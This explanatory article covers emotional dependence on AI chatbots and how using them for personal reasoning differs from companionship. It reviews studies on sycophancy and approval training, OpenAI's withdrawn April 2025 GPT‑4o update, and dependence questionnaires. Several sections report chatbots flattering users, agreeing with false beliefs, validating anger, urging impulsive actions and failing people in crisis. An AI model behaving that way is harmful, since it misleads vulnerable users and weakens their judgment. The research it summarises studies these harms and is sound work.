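# Emotional dependence and psychological harm from AI chatbots, and how using them to reason differs

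## What people do with chatbots and where the worry comes from

A chatbot is a program that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. Widely used chatbots run on large language models, which companies train on enormous amounts of text until they can plausibly continue almost any piece of writing. People use chatbots to draft emails and fix code, and many also use the same program, sometimes in the same conversation, to talk about a divorce or get through a lonely evening. Researchers, courts and the companies now have to ask whether such personal use harms people, helps them or has little effect.

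Someone thinking of leaving a job might use a chatbot in four ways. Asking it to cut a CV to one page is an impersonal task, because the answer depends on almost nothing about the person's life. Telling it about savings, rent and a partner's objections and asking whether the plan is sound is reasoning with personal context, which means giving the chatbot facts about one's life so that it can help analyse a question or decision. Writing to it at midnight about a humiliating meeting in order to calm down is emotional support use. Talking to it every evening because it is good company is companionship use, where the purpose is company, affection or a relationship. One person may do all four in a week, so the terms describe uses rather than types of people.

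### Companion apps and general assistants

People confided in computers long before language models existed. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, built the first chatbot, ELIZA, between 1964 and 1966, and its users wanted privacy when they confided in it (IEEE Spectrum, *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World’s First Chatbot*). Weizenbaum (1966) explained in *ELIZA* that the program scanned a sentence for keywords, matched the sentence to a template and rearranged the pieces. For example, it turned "I am" followed by any phrase into "How long have you been" followed by the same phrase. If it found no keyword, it printed a stock remark or returned to something from earlier in the conversation.

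Weizenbaum's main scripts for ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist, because a therapist can seem to know nothing about the world without looking foolish. A patient who mentions a boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum wrote that this assumption helps the speaker keep "his sense of being heard and understood". ELIZA was not trained on people's approval of its replies and kept no files on its users, so at least part of a chatbot's appeal comes from what people assume about it.

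Replika, a companion app launched in 2017, lets users design an avatar, name it and choose whether it is a friend or a romantic partner. It grew from 2 million users in early 2018 to more than 30 million by August 2024, according to figures collected in *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025). On Character.AI, users write characters for other users to talk to. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of that service, found that only about 5% of its popular characters were described as being in a relationship that was plainly not intimate. Many of these were relatives, and one, a "happy awkward family", had drawn more than 35 million interactions. Some users described a use closer to emotional support, such as replaying situations that had earlier set off a mental health episode.

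General assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are marketed instead for help with work, study and everyday questions, but people look for company in both kinds of chatbot. Manoli and colleagues surveyed 202 people who used ChatGPT or Replika for more than three hours a week, and interviewed 30. Some treated Replika as a writing assistant and some treated ChatGPT as a confidant, and users of both liked much the same things, including constant availability and endless patience. The study shows that this overlap exists, but it can't show how common it is because it sampled only heavy users.

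How much ordinary chatbot use looks like companionship depends on whether a study counts topics or the roles people give the chatbot. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* puts about 70% of consumer use outside work and 11% under "expressing", which covers personal reflection, exploration and play. UNU's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* reports that, in the same data, relationships and personal reflection account for 1.9% of messages and games and role-play for 0.4%. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) sorted chat logs by role and found that the chatbot was an adviser in 47.6% of turns, an assistant in 38.1% and a companion in 14.2%, with the companion share growing over time. A count of topics would miss the companionship when someone chats to ChatGPT about football for company. All these figures are shares of messages or turns, so they don't show how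 many people use chatbots in each way.

Users also report benefits. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that 20% of posts about therapy on Reddit's ChatGPT forum described a positive effect on the writer's life, compared with 4.9% of posts about companionship and 1.8% of all posts. These percentages would not apply to users in general, because people post when they have something to tell.

### How a chatbot produces a reply

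The app first combines the company's instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far and the new message into one text. The model then gives a score to every possible next token, meaning a word or a piece of a word, and converts the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, usually one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the reply is complete.

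A chatbot's reply depends on the text it receives, so a single sentence from the user can change it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without an added line such as "I think the answer is B", and recording the probabilities of the four letters just before the model answered. Comparing the two versions separates the effect of the added line from how strongly the model initially favoured its own answer. A claim credited to a professor shifted the probabilities more than the same claim from someone unreliable.

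A language model keeps nothing from one chat to the next. Memory comes from the software around the model, which stores details about the user and, when they look relevant, adds them to the text the model receives. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) announced a first test of this feature in February 2024. In one example, a parent mentions a toddler who loves jellyfish, and when the parent later asks for help with a birthday card, ChatGPT suggests a jellyfish in a party hat. In April 2025 the company extended the feature from saved notes to all of a paying user's past conversations, and in June it gave free users a lighter version.

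The current help page, OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, adds files and connected apps such as Gmail to the possible sources. Users can read and correct a summary of what the system has stored, but the summary is incomplete. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it. A temporary chat set to "Unpersonalized" does not use stored memories or add to them. All these sources, together with what the user types, make up the personal context of a reply. This context can make advice fit the user's circumstances, but it can also make the chatbot seem like someone who knows them. Researchers have begun to measure whether it also makes replies more agreeable.

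### Training on approval

A base model, which has only had its first training on text, can continue a piece of writing but makes a poor assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company fine-tunes the base model on examples of good responses and then uses reinforcement learning. In this second step, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and the training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals track things like whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether people like it.

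People's preferences usually enter a chatbot's training through comparisons. Raters see two responses and pick one, and a second model, the preference model, learns to predict their picks and then scores new responses. If raters tend to prefer responses that tell them they are right, the preference model will score such responses higher. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for this tendency in 15,000 pairs of responses that people had compared, describing each pair by 23 features. Whether a response matched the user's views was among the best predictors of which one people chose. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability of a response being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful responses.

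A modest taste can still have a large effect once training pushes on it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how, for an idealised version of the procedure (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). Training changes the probability of each response according to

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

where β is the strength of the training pressure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time and corrects it 80% of the time, and that agreement earns one more point of reward. At β = 1 the share of agreement rises to about 40%, and at β = 2 to about 65%. If correction earns the extra point, the same pressure drives agreement down. And a model that almost never agreed in the first place has little to amplify.

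Whether agreeing with the user or correcting them earns a higher reward therefore has to be measured. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user states or hints at a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. When the researchers sampled several responses to each question and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the others.

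Approval training is only part of the cause. Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of open models at successive stages of training and found that every base model already leaned towards a claim in the prompt, before any training on human ratings. The base models mostly kept their answers when told "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", but later training made every model more likely to drop its answer. These were small models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the pattern may differ in the largest ones.

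Warmth is a related problem, partly because companies deliberately train chatbots to be warm. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote chatbot responses in a friendlier style, trying to keep the content the same, and trained five models on them. Errors on factual and medical questions rose by 7.4 percentage points on average. When the user's message also expressed sadness, the gap between the warm models and the originals widened to 11.9 points. Three models trained on responses in a cold style did about as well as before or better, which suggests that the warmth, not the retraining, caused the extra errors. This matters for emotional support because warm models lost the most accuracy with the people most likely to want a warm reply.

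### The April 2025 update

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT‑4o, the model that most ChatGPT users then talked to. By Sunday the 27th staff had noticed a problem. They changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the withdrawn model's responses "overly supportive but disingenuous" and put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million. In a fuller account, OpenAI later said that besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

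OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes in the update, which had each looked good individually, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. One of these changes was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company added that memory sometimes made the effect worse, though it had no evidence that it did so broadly. This is a company's account of its own mistake, and it does not say how much each change contributed. It fits what Shapira and colleagues would predict when a reward starts to favour agreement.

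Users' approval had helped to make the model sycophantic, and it also helped to hide the problem during testing. The automated evaluations looked fine, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy, and the company trusted the users' judgment and released the model.

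Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or side with the user at the expense of accuracy, is hard to define. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers and separates responses that favour a person's positions from those that favour the person, for instance by praising their intelligence or endorsing their anger. Both kinds can be open or can work through tone and omission. Forty-four of the papers dealt with open agreement on matters of fact, and only five with subtler ways of putting the user's comfort first. In the same team's survey of 106 experts, 94.3% called sycophancy a significant problem, but the experts disagreed about which behaviours count. Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model tested on one benchmark and the least on another, because the two measure different things.

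Sycophancy also varies with the topic of conversation. Anthropic studied personal guidance in a sample of a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026. Its classifier detected sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). The company then trained a newer model, Opus 4.7, partly on guidance examples, and reports that its sycophancy rate on relationships was half that of its predecessor. So training can increase or reduce sycophancy.

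### Four worries

OpenAI's account of the April update mentions mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour together. It is better to consider these worries separately, because they concern different people and require different evidence.

People who are emotionally dependent on a chatbot need it in order to feel all right. They become distressed when it is unavailable and have difficulty cutting down. Manoli and colleagues recount that when OpenAI withdrew GPT‑4o in August 2025, users complained so widely that the company temporarily brought it back. Such complaints could come from dependence or from ordinary annoyance at losing a product one likes, and telling the two apart takes careful measurement.

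Another fear is that long conversations with an agreeable chatbot can cause delusions or make them worse. People informally call this AI psychosis, but it is not a diagnosis. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the April update grew out of a New York Times article by Kashmir Hill about people sent "spiraling" by chatbot answers. Sycophancy could plausibly contribute, because a chatbot may agree with a false belief turn after turn, and its memory can carry that belief into the next chat. But some people already have delusions when they start talking to a chatbot.

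With self-harm, the danger may lie in a single conversation, when a person in crisis turns to a chatbot and it either encourages self-harm or fails to direct them to help. Several bereaved families have sued. Researchers can learn very little about this risk from an average over thousands of contented users.

People can lose independent judgment without feeling distressed. This loss includes getting worse advice than one realises and instrumental dependency, which is relying on a chatbot for tasks and decisions one could handle alone. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In their experiments, with 2,405 participants in total, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility for their part in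 a conflict. This worry applies most to reasoning with personal context, which seems the most sensible of the personal uses.

Someone who spends every night with a companion app and someone who weighs up a job offer with ChatGPT differ in what they want from the conversation and how long they stay. They may also differ in how much the software has stored about them, how warm its replies are, and how they were feeling before they opened it. Which of these differences contribute to harm, and which only accompany it?

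## How to tell companionship from reasoning with personal context

We need to tell companionship from reasoning before we can ask which of these differences cause harm. Private details can appear in both. Someone who tells a chatbot about a debt they have hidden from their family may be confiding in it as they would in a friend, or they may want a repayment plan, which would be useless if it left out the debt.

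Disclosure of personal data is a weak sign of companionship. *Bowling with ChatGPT* examined 300 donated chat histories and found that users revealed personal data in more than 35% of the turns in which they treated ChatGPT as a companion, compared with 18–20% of those in which they treated it as an adviser or an assistant. But personal data also appeared more than half the time when people were looking for jobs or drafting emails, about as often as when they discussed their health. A cover letter, for example, needs the applicant's name and past employers, and perhaps the reason for a gap between jobs. Sorting conversations by disclosure would misclassify the cover letter as companionship and miss someone who plays word games with a chatbot every night for company but reveals nothing.

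### Five tests

Five questions do better, though each has a weakness and none is enough alone.

The first thing to consider is what the person wants. Someone who wants relief is satisfied when they feel better, while someone who wants an answer is satisfied when they learn something, even something unwelcome. Researchers who study companionship make a similar distinction. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, use a definition of machine companionship as "autotelic", meaning that people value it for its own sake. But people don't always know what they want. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, interviewed 18 people in the US who used general assistants for emotional support. One could not remember how this use had started, and noticed it only when they wondered, "why do I feel so upset by this conversation?"

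Another sign is whether the exchange ends in something outside the chat, such as a phone call or a decision not to move house. Reasoning, unlike company, has a natural stopping point. The donated histories offer some indirect evidence. ChatGPT often ends a reply with a question or an offer to continue, and users took it up in 42.3% of companion conversations but only 25.3% of adviser conversations. Still, good reasoning can end in a decision to do nothing, and a person can leave every chat with a plan that the chatbot chose.

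Another question is whether the user can check the answer and is prepared to reject it. A user can check a savings plan against a bank statement, but has no similar way to check "you deserve better." Asking people whether they trust the chatbot's advice would not separate the uses, because Replika and ChatGPT users in the survey by Manoli and colleagues trusted their chatbot's competence about equally. Replika users did have far more emotional trust in their chatbot, and were readier to admit their worst mistakes to it, for example.

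Another test is whether the chatbot replaces a person. One Replika user told Manoli and colleagues that he stopped looking for human dates as soon as he met his chatbot companion. For most of the people Vecchione and colleagues followed, the chatbot instead filled gaps, such as when a therapist was unavailable or a worry seemed too small to bring to a friend. Applying this test requires knowing what the person would otherwise have done, which is often a guess. A chatbot that helps with a hard decision may also replace a friend who would have given advice, so the test is better at identifying a risk than at showing how someone is using the chatbot.

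The last test is how the user reacts to losing access. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a study in which Replika users imagined losing their companion, a pet, or a favourite app, brand or car. They expected to be about as disappointed over the companion as over the other things, but to mourn it more than any other technology. Only a pet would be mourned more. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) covers practical use. Knowledge workers kept diaries through four days without language models, and the diaries showed gaps in how they worked.

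Companionship and practical use are harder to separate when a model is actually withdrawn. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the protest against OpenAI's removal of GPT‑4o in August 2025. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model and 13% described dependence on it for work, including one from a user who called the loss "a huge blow to business". Of the 192 posts about work, 93 also expressed attachment. The posts came from only 381 accounts, all using the protest's hashtag, so the percentages don't describe users in general. But they show that distress at losing a chatbot is not enough to identify companionship, which also depends on what the person misses.

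### One quarrel, three conversations

Suppose a chatbot user named Nora has quarrelled with her sister. Their father comes home from hospital on Friday, and someone has to stay with him for the first week. The sister lives nearby and has done most of the visiting. On the phone she told Nora, "You only turn up when it suits you," and Nora hung up. They have not spoken for nine days.

Nora could bring this to a chatbot in three ways, giving it the same facts each time. She could look for comfort by writing that she can't sleep and needs to talk to someone. She could look for a verdict by asking it to be honest and say whether her sister was out of line. Or she could look for analysis by writing that she has to ring her sister before Friday, and asking what her sister might have meant, what she herself may be leaving out, and what she should find out on the call.

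| | For comfort | For a verdict | For analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does Nora want? | To feel calmer | To hear that she was right | To know how to handle the call |
| What happens afterwards? | She gets some sleep | Perhaps nothing, or she puts off the call | She rings her sister |
| Can she check the reply? | There is little in it to check | Only against her sister's account, which she has not asked for | Yes, on the phone |
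| Whom might the chatbot replace? | A friend she could have rung | A friend who knows both sisters | An adviser, though the chat leads back to her sister |
| What if the chatbot is down? | She has a worse night | She looks for someone else to agree with her | She makes the call less well prepared |

The request for a verdict is the easiest to misjudge because it looks like reasoning. Nora supplies facts, asks a question and demands honesty, and the reply may weigh both sides. But the chatbot has only her account of the quarrel, and careful argument can't make up for the lack of her sister's. In this version, Nora will also accept only one answer. If the chatbot took her sister's side, she would explain again, adding details in her own favour, until it agreed with her. That might not take long, since chatbots tend to side with the user more readily than people do. Nora would then get her relief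 from a conclusion about her sister, and she might act on it by waiting for an apology as Friday approaches.

Some requests for a verdict are real questions. Nora's would be one if she were deciding whether to apologise and would do so if the answer went against her. The test is what she would do after each possible answer. If she would respond to a "no" only by rephrasing the question, she wants comfort. Wanting comfort is fine, but asking for it openly would make her less likely to mistake the reply for a finding.

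### A one-year test

These tests sort conversations and may not work for sorting people. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that coming to a chatbot for practical reasons keeps a person safe from the problems of companionship.

Researchers went back to 149 US adults who had taken part in a five-week experiment on social and emotional uses of AI in the summer of 2024, and 114 answered a new survey in August 2025. At the end of the experiment, participants had rated four motives for using AI: finding information or improving their abilities (instrumental), enjoyment, relief from loneliness, and escape from stress or problems. A year later, they rated ten statements about problematic use, meaning use that is hard to control and interferes with the rest of life, such as losing sleep or hiding from family how much they used AI. The experiment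 had required some participants to talk to a chatbot about personal matters every day. A year on, they did not differ reliably from the rest, so the researchers analysed everyone together.

All four motives predicted higher scores for problematic use a year later, after the researchers adjusted for age, education and mental health. The coefficients were 0.33 for social motives, 0.31 for escape, 0.29 for entertainment and 0.20 for instrumental (practical) motives. People whose instrumental motives were one standard deviation stronger (a typical distance from the average) therefore scored about a fifth of a point higher on a scale from 1 to 5. This difference is small, but if practical motives protected people, those with stronger ones would be expected to score lower.

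Suh and colleagues then used mediation analysis to test whether emotional use of AI might help explain the link. This method splits the link between an earlier measure and a later one into a part that runs through a third variable, here emotional use, and a part that does not. They measured emotional use by how strongly people agreed that they used AI "to overcome certain difficulties" and "to manage my feelings".

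For each standard deviation of instrumental motive in 2024, people reported 0.41 standard deviations more emotional use in 2025. Among people with equally strong instrumental motives, each standard deviation of emotional use went with 0.67 standard deviations more problematic use. Multiplying the two gives the part of the link between instrumental motive and problematic use that runs through emotional use, which the study reports as 0.28. Only 0.02 was left over, too little to distinguish from zero, so among people who used AI equally for emotional purposes, instrumental motives a year earlier barely predicted problematic use. The indirect part is 94% of the total, though the researchers warn that this ratio is unstable in such a small sample.

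How often people used AI mattered less. When the researchers put emotional use, practical use, social pressure and frequency into one model, emotional use mediated 0.25 of the instrumental link and frequency mediated 0.05.

The study can't establish that practical use led to emotional use and then to problematic use, because the researchers did not ask about emotional use in 2024. Participants reported both emotional and problematic use in the same 2025 survey, so losing control over their chatbot use could have led to the emotional use, or a bad month could have raised both. The measure of emotional use could also include reasoning with personal context. For example, someone who uses a chatbot to think through a custody arrangement could truthfully agree that it helps them to overcome difficulties. When the researchers repeated the analysis with each of the measure's two statements alone,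 they still found the indirect path from practical use through emotional use to problematic use, but its size varied a good deal.

The instrumental scale also did not distinguish people who used AI only for tasks. Nearly everyone had strong instrumental motives: the average was 3.44 out of 4, and 38% gave the highest possible rating. People with stronger instrumental motives also tended to score higher on the other three motives. When the researchers entered all four motives together, the instrumental coefficient fell to 0.09, and none of the four coefficients was statistically distinguishable from zero. Practical motives may therefore have predicted later problems because they are one sign of general enthusiasm for AI.

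Few participants had much of a problem. The average score was 1.62, and only seven people scored above the midpoint of the scale. People who dropped out were more impulsive and more likely to report a mental health condition, so the study probably lost some of those most at risk. The study also left out two statements from the original scale, on anxiety when the chatbot is unavailable and on failed attempts to cut down, because another questionnaire in the same survey covered them. Those are the two main signs of emotional dependence, so a high score here means something slightly different. The study gives good reason not to treat practical motives as a sign of safety, but only weak evidence about how problems develop.

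### Drift from tasks to confidences

Users' histories are more direct evidence that practical use can become personal. Most of the 18 people in the study by Vecchione and colleagues first used a chatbot for work, school or looking things up. Over time they began to consult it about relationships, vent to it or use it to diagnose themselves, often without noticing the change. The researchers call this relational drift. Manoli and colleagues interviewed a father who began by asking ChatGPT medical questions after his son was diagnosed with a chronic condition, and ended up confiding in it. About a third of the 15 ChatGPT users they interviewed had come to use it emotionally, and about half of the 15 Replika users had moved the other way, towards practical help.

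Some relationships that users describe as romantic also began with tasks. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to classify 1,506 top-ranked posts from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum for people with AI partners. In 10.2% of the posts the relationship began unintentionally, and in 6.5% the writer had sought one out. The relationship began with productive work in 6.6% of all posts, about two fifths of those that said how it began. Far more posts mentioned a relationship with ChatGPT (36.7%) than with Replika (1.6%), though Replika users have their own forums.

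These figures call for caution. Five posts in six did not say how the relationship began. Pataranutaporn and colleagues point out that members who introduce themselves often stress that they never sought an AI partner, which helps them come across as sensible when outsiders mock them. Some of their stories may therefore be neater than what happened.

A larger problem is that all this evidence comes from looking back at people who ended up using chatbots for emotional purposes, so it can't show how many people who use a chatbot for spreadsheets will ever confide in it. Answering that requires following ordinary users over time, and the two studies of chat logs that do so reached different results. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) examined logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot and from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Users' topics changed little over time, and in several groups small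 talk became slightly rarer. In the donated ChatGPT histories, by contrast, the share of participants who treated ChatGPT as a companion at least once in a month rose from around 40% in May 2024 to nearly 70% by mid-2025, though companion turns still made up only 9.1% of the average participant's use, up from 5.7%.

The donated histories are probably a better guide than WildChat to how much people confide in chatbots. WildChat's users know that others will see their conversations, so they have good reason to leave out secrets, and a count of small talk would miss someone who discusses a divorce. But the donors were unusually committed users, with at least 100 conversations each, and ChatGPT was changing. The rise followed the release of GPT‑4o, which made talking aloud to the chatbot more natural, and companion turns made up 35.2% of spoken exchanges, compared with 13.7% of other exchanges.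 Over the same period, the share of ChatGPT's turns containing human-like language, such as saying that it was glad, rose from 30% to around 60%, while users' tendency to address it as a person barely changed. Changes in ChatGPT may therefore explain some of the apparent shift in how people use it.

### Different in kind, or a continuum?

People who think the uses differ in kind can point to how differently users see the two sorts of chatbot. When Manoli and colleagues asked users to rank 16 possible roles, ChatGPT users put "assistant" first and "partner" last, while Replika users put "friend" first. Replika users also reported far more love for their chatbot. On this view, the two uses can occur together and still differ in kind, as a meal and a meeting do at a business lunch.

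The best evidence for a continuum comes from Sahandi and Banks, who reanalysed a survey of 467 adults in the US and UK who used chatbots socially. They used latent profile analysis to group people by their overall pattern of answers on five measures: how useful people found the chatbot, how enriching, how much in tune with them, how close to their sense of self, and how capable of feeling. The most attached of the five groups, 6.5% of the sample, rated usefulness as a motive at 6.95 out of 7, while the most detached group, 8.3% of the sample, rated it at 4.56. If usefulness and closeness were rival motives, the most attached group should have rated usefulness lowest. Even this group gave only middling ratings to the chatbot's ability to feel.

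This result has two weak points. Everyone in the sample already used chatbots socially, so it includes no purely practical users, who would be at the far end of the continuum. Participants also reported how much qualities such as "useful" and "effective" motivated them to interact with their companion, so a lonely person might well call a companion effective because it relieves loneliness.

Sahandi and Banks list eight earlier ways researchers have sorted users, each with two to seven groups. One divides voice assistant users by whether they see the device as a servant, a partner or a master. Another sorts companion chatbot users into seven groups based on how much they use the chatbots, how lonely they are and whether their use is problematic. These differences suggest that the groupings depend heavily on what each researcher chose to measure.

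The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the case for a difference in kind is mostly about what people use chatbots for, while the case for a continuum is mostly about the people who use them. Nora can want comfort on Monday and a plan on Tuesday. These are different purposes, but a study that labels her a "companion user" or a "task user" will be wrong on one of the two days. Mixed use like this is common. In a follow-up of people who kept using chatbots, *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that nearly half described several types of use at the start, and more than half did so later. Comparisons between groups of users therefore probably understate how much the uses differ, since each group's use includes a good deal of the other kind.

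## How to measure dependence and count the people affected

People often use the same chatbot for different purposes, so which app someone opens, or how often, does not show whether they depend on it. Researchers usually measure dependence with a questionnaire. To estimate how many people are affected, they survey a sample or search chat logs for signs of trouble. Percentages from surveys and logs can differ by a factor of a hundred or more, mostly because the two methods count different things.

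### Twelve statements

The LLM-D12, or Large Language Model Dependency Scale, is designed to measure practical and emotional reliance separately. It has six statements about instrumental dependency and six about relationship dependency, and people rate each one from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 6 ("strongly agree"). Tran, El-Haj and colleagues (2026) explain in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* that the scale has no neutral midpoint because its designers wanted people to take a definite position.

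Omar and Elise are invented users. Omar plans everything with ChatGPT, including his meals, his budget and whether to change jobs. He shows it his payslips and medical letters and feels uneasy deciding without it, but has never thought of it as company. Elise talks every evening to a chatbot she calls her partner, and makes her own decisions. The table shortens the English statements that Coşkun Aslan, Uncular and colleagues (2026) list in *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model*, and gives the points each user might score.

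| Statement, in short | Omar | Elise |
|---|---|---|
| Less confident in decisions without it | 5 | 2 |
| Loses track of time while using it | 3 | 5 |
| Finds tasks more rewarding with it | 5 | 2 |
| Consults it on decisions they could make alone | 6 | 1 |
| Goes to it first for help with decisions | 6 | 1 |
| Uneasy making decisions without it | 5 | 1 |
| Instrumental dependency (out of 36) | 30 | 12 |
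| Shares details of private life with it | 6 | 6 |
| Treats it as a genuine companion | 1 | 6 |
| Feels less alone when they need to talk | 1 | 6 |
| Finds that it makes socialising more interesting | 1 | 3 |
| Uses it solely as a tool and shares no feelings (reversed) | 4 | 6 |
| Feels less alone and has less need to talk to others | 1 | 5 |
| Relationship dependency (out of 36) | 14 | 32 |

Disagreeing with the reversed statement is a sign of dependency, so its score is 7 minus the answer. Elise answered 1, so she gets 6 points. Dividing each total by six puts the results back on the original scale. Omar averages 5.0 for instrumental dependency and 2.3 for relationship dependency, while Elise averages 2.0 and 5.3.

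The scale separates the two users well, but Omar's relationship score is too high. He feels no companionship, yet he scores 14, eight points above the minimum of 6. Five of those eight points come from the statement "I share details about my private life with it." Anyone who gives a chatbot personal context to reason about a problem will gain points on this statement.

Omar's other three extra points come from the reversed statement, which combines several claims. He does use ChatGPT solely as a tool, but he can't fully agree that he shares no feelings with it. He has told it how much he dreads going to work, because that affects whether he should leave. Coşkun Aslan and colleagues dropped this statement from the Turkish version and found that the remaining 11 fitted the intended two-part structure.

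There is a statistical case for keeping the statement about private life. Tran and colleagues checked how well each statement fit with the rest of its half of the questionnaire. This one scored 0.54, above the usual minimum of 0.30 and close to the 0.56 for treating the chatbot as a genuine companion. People who told a chatbot about their private lives tended to report companionship too. But the statement can still mislead about a particular person. Without it, Omar's relationship average would fall from 2.3 to 1.6, while Elise's would fall only from 5.3 to 5.2. A study of people who reason with personal context should therefore report its results with and without the statement.

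The six statements in the relationship half also omit the two main signs of emotional dependence, which are distress at the chatbot's absence and failed attempts to cut down. The nearest statement, about feeling uneasy when deciding without the chatbot, is in the instrumental half. Elise's 5.3 therefore shows that she treats the chatbot as a companion and finds it a comfort, but not whether she could stop using it. Tran and colleagues interpret the scale in line with the view that dependency is not necessarily dysfunctional.

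Researchers have tested the scale in several languages. Tran and colleagues gave it to 386 adults in Spain, and Coşkun Aslan and colleagues to 387 in Turkey. In both countries the answers fell into the two intended groups, and people with higher scores tended to trust their chatbot more and to score higher on a measure of internet addiction. Scores had little or no relation to how much people enjoy thinking hard, so dependence doesn't appear to be limited to people who dislike thinking. Both studies deliberately recruited people who used a chatbot almost daily or felt that they relied on one. This makes sense for testing a questionnaire, but the average scores can't be used to estimate how common dependence is in the general population.

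### Scales modelled on addiction

The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale has 11 statements that follow the criteria for addiction in DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. According to Tran and colleagues, they cover preoccupation with ChatGPT, withdrawal, tolerance (needing more of it to get the same effect), loss of control, conflict with the rest of life, and using it to change one's mood.

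Such a scale can find problems that the LLM-D12 misses. Elise might hardly mind a week's holiday without her chatbot, while Omar might have repeatedly tried and failed to stop consulting ChatGPT about every purchase. On the LLM-D12, Elise looks like the one with the emotional problem, but Omar would score worse on questions about control and withdrawal.

The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale reduces every kind of reliance to a single score from mild to severe. Tran and colleagues object that people who use a chatbot intensively to save time can get similar scores to people who use it to cope with loneliness. If a researcher added up all 12 LLM-D12 answers for each of the invented users, Omar and Elise would both get 44 out of 72, and the total would hide the difference between them. If a study finds that people with high scores for problematic use are lonelier, a single score can't show whether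 users like Omar or users like Elise account for the result.

A six-item scale for conversational AI adapts a measure of social media addiction, and an eight-item scale for chatbot dependence draws on work about smartphones. A scale based on addiction theory can still separate "existential" from "functional" dependence, as the 18-item LLMs Dependence Scale does. Because these scales have similar names, it is easy to mistake a result from one for a result from another. The statements in the questionnaire are the best guide to what a study measured.

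### Is it an addiction?

Onour Impram of Marmara University, Attila Szabo of Széchenyi István University and their colleagues reviewed 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots for the journal *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. They accept that these bonds can matter a great deal to people, but they conclude that the studies do not show either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction (Dolan, 2026, *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*).

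Much of their argument concerns definitions. In attachment theory, an attachment figure is someone a person wants to stay close to, turns to in distress, misses when separated, and relies on as a secure base for exploring the world. Elise clearly turns to her chatbot for comfort, but the LLM-D12 doesn't measure whether the chatbot also makes her braver about meeting people or trying new things. Addiction requires that people lose control of a habit, let it crowd out other priorities, or continue it despite real harm. Wanting reassurance from a chatbot every night does not by itself meet that standard.

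The reviewers also complain that researchers group very different machines together. The 12 studies they reviewed included physical robots as well as software, and older scripted chatbots as well as ones that run on language models. Studying how people bond with an animal-like robot in a care home may reveal little about how people bond with ChatGPT.

People who defend the addiction scales could argue, for one, that the review shows a lack of proof, which is different from proof that nobody is addicted. It covers only twelve studies, and the reviewers do not present the set as exhaustive. The records of their original database search had not survived, so they had to check every study against published records.

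People also describe losing control in their own words. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed users' accounts of their own addictive chatbot use in 334 Reddit entries from 14 forums. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes an earlier survey of 123 Replika users, in which those who rated the relationship more highly also reported more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms. When Replika removed its erotic role-play, users reacted with grief, anger and distress. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares these reactions to withdrawal, but acknowledges that they may not be clinically diagnosable.

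This evidence shows that some people are struggling, but it is weaker evidence of a distinct disorder. Shen and colleagues chose posts in which people described addictive use, so the posts can show what such use feels like but not how common it is. The survey recruited Replika users from social media groups about companion chatbots, where devoted users are likely to gather. The reaction to Replika's change is also ambiguous, because distress at separation can be a sign of addiction or of attachment, like the grief people feel when a friend moves away.

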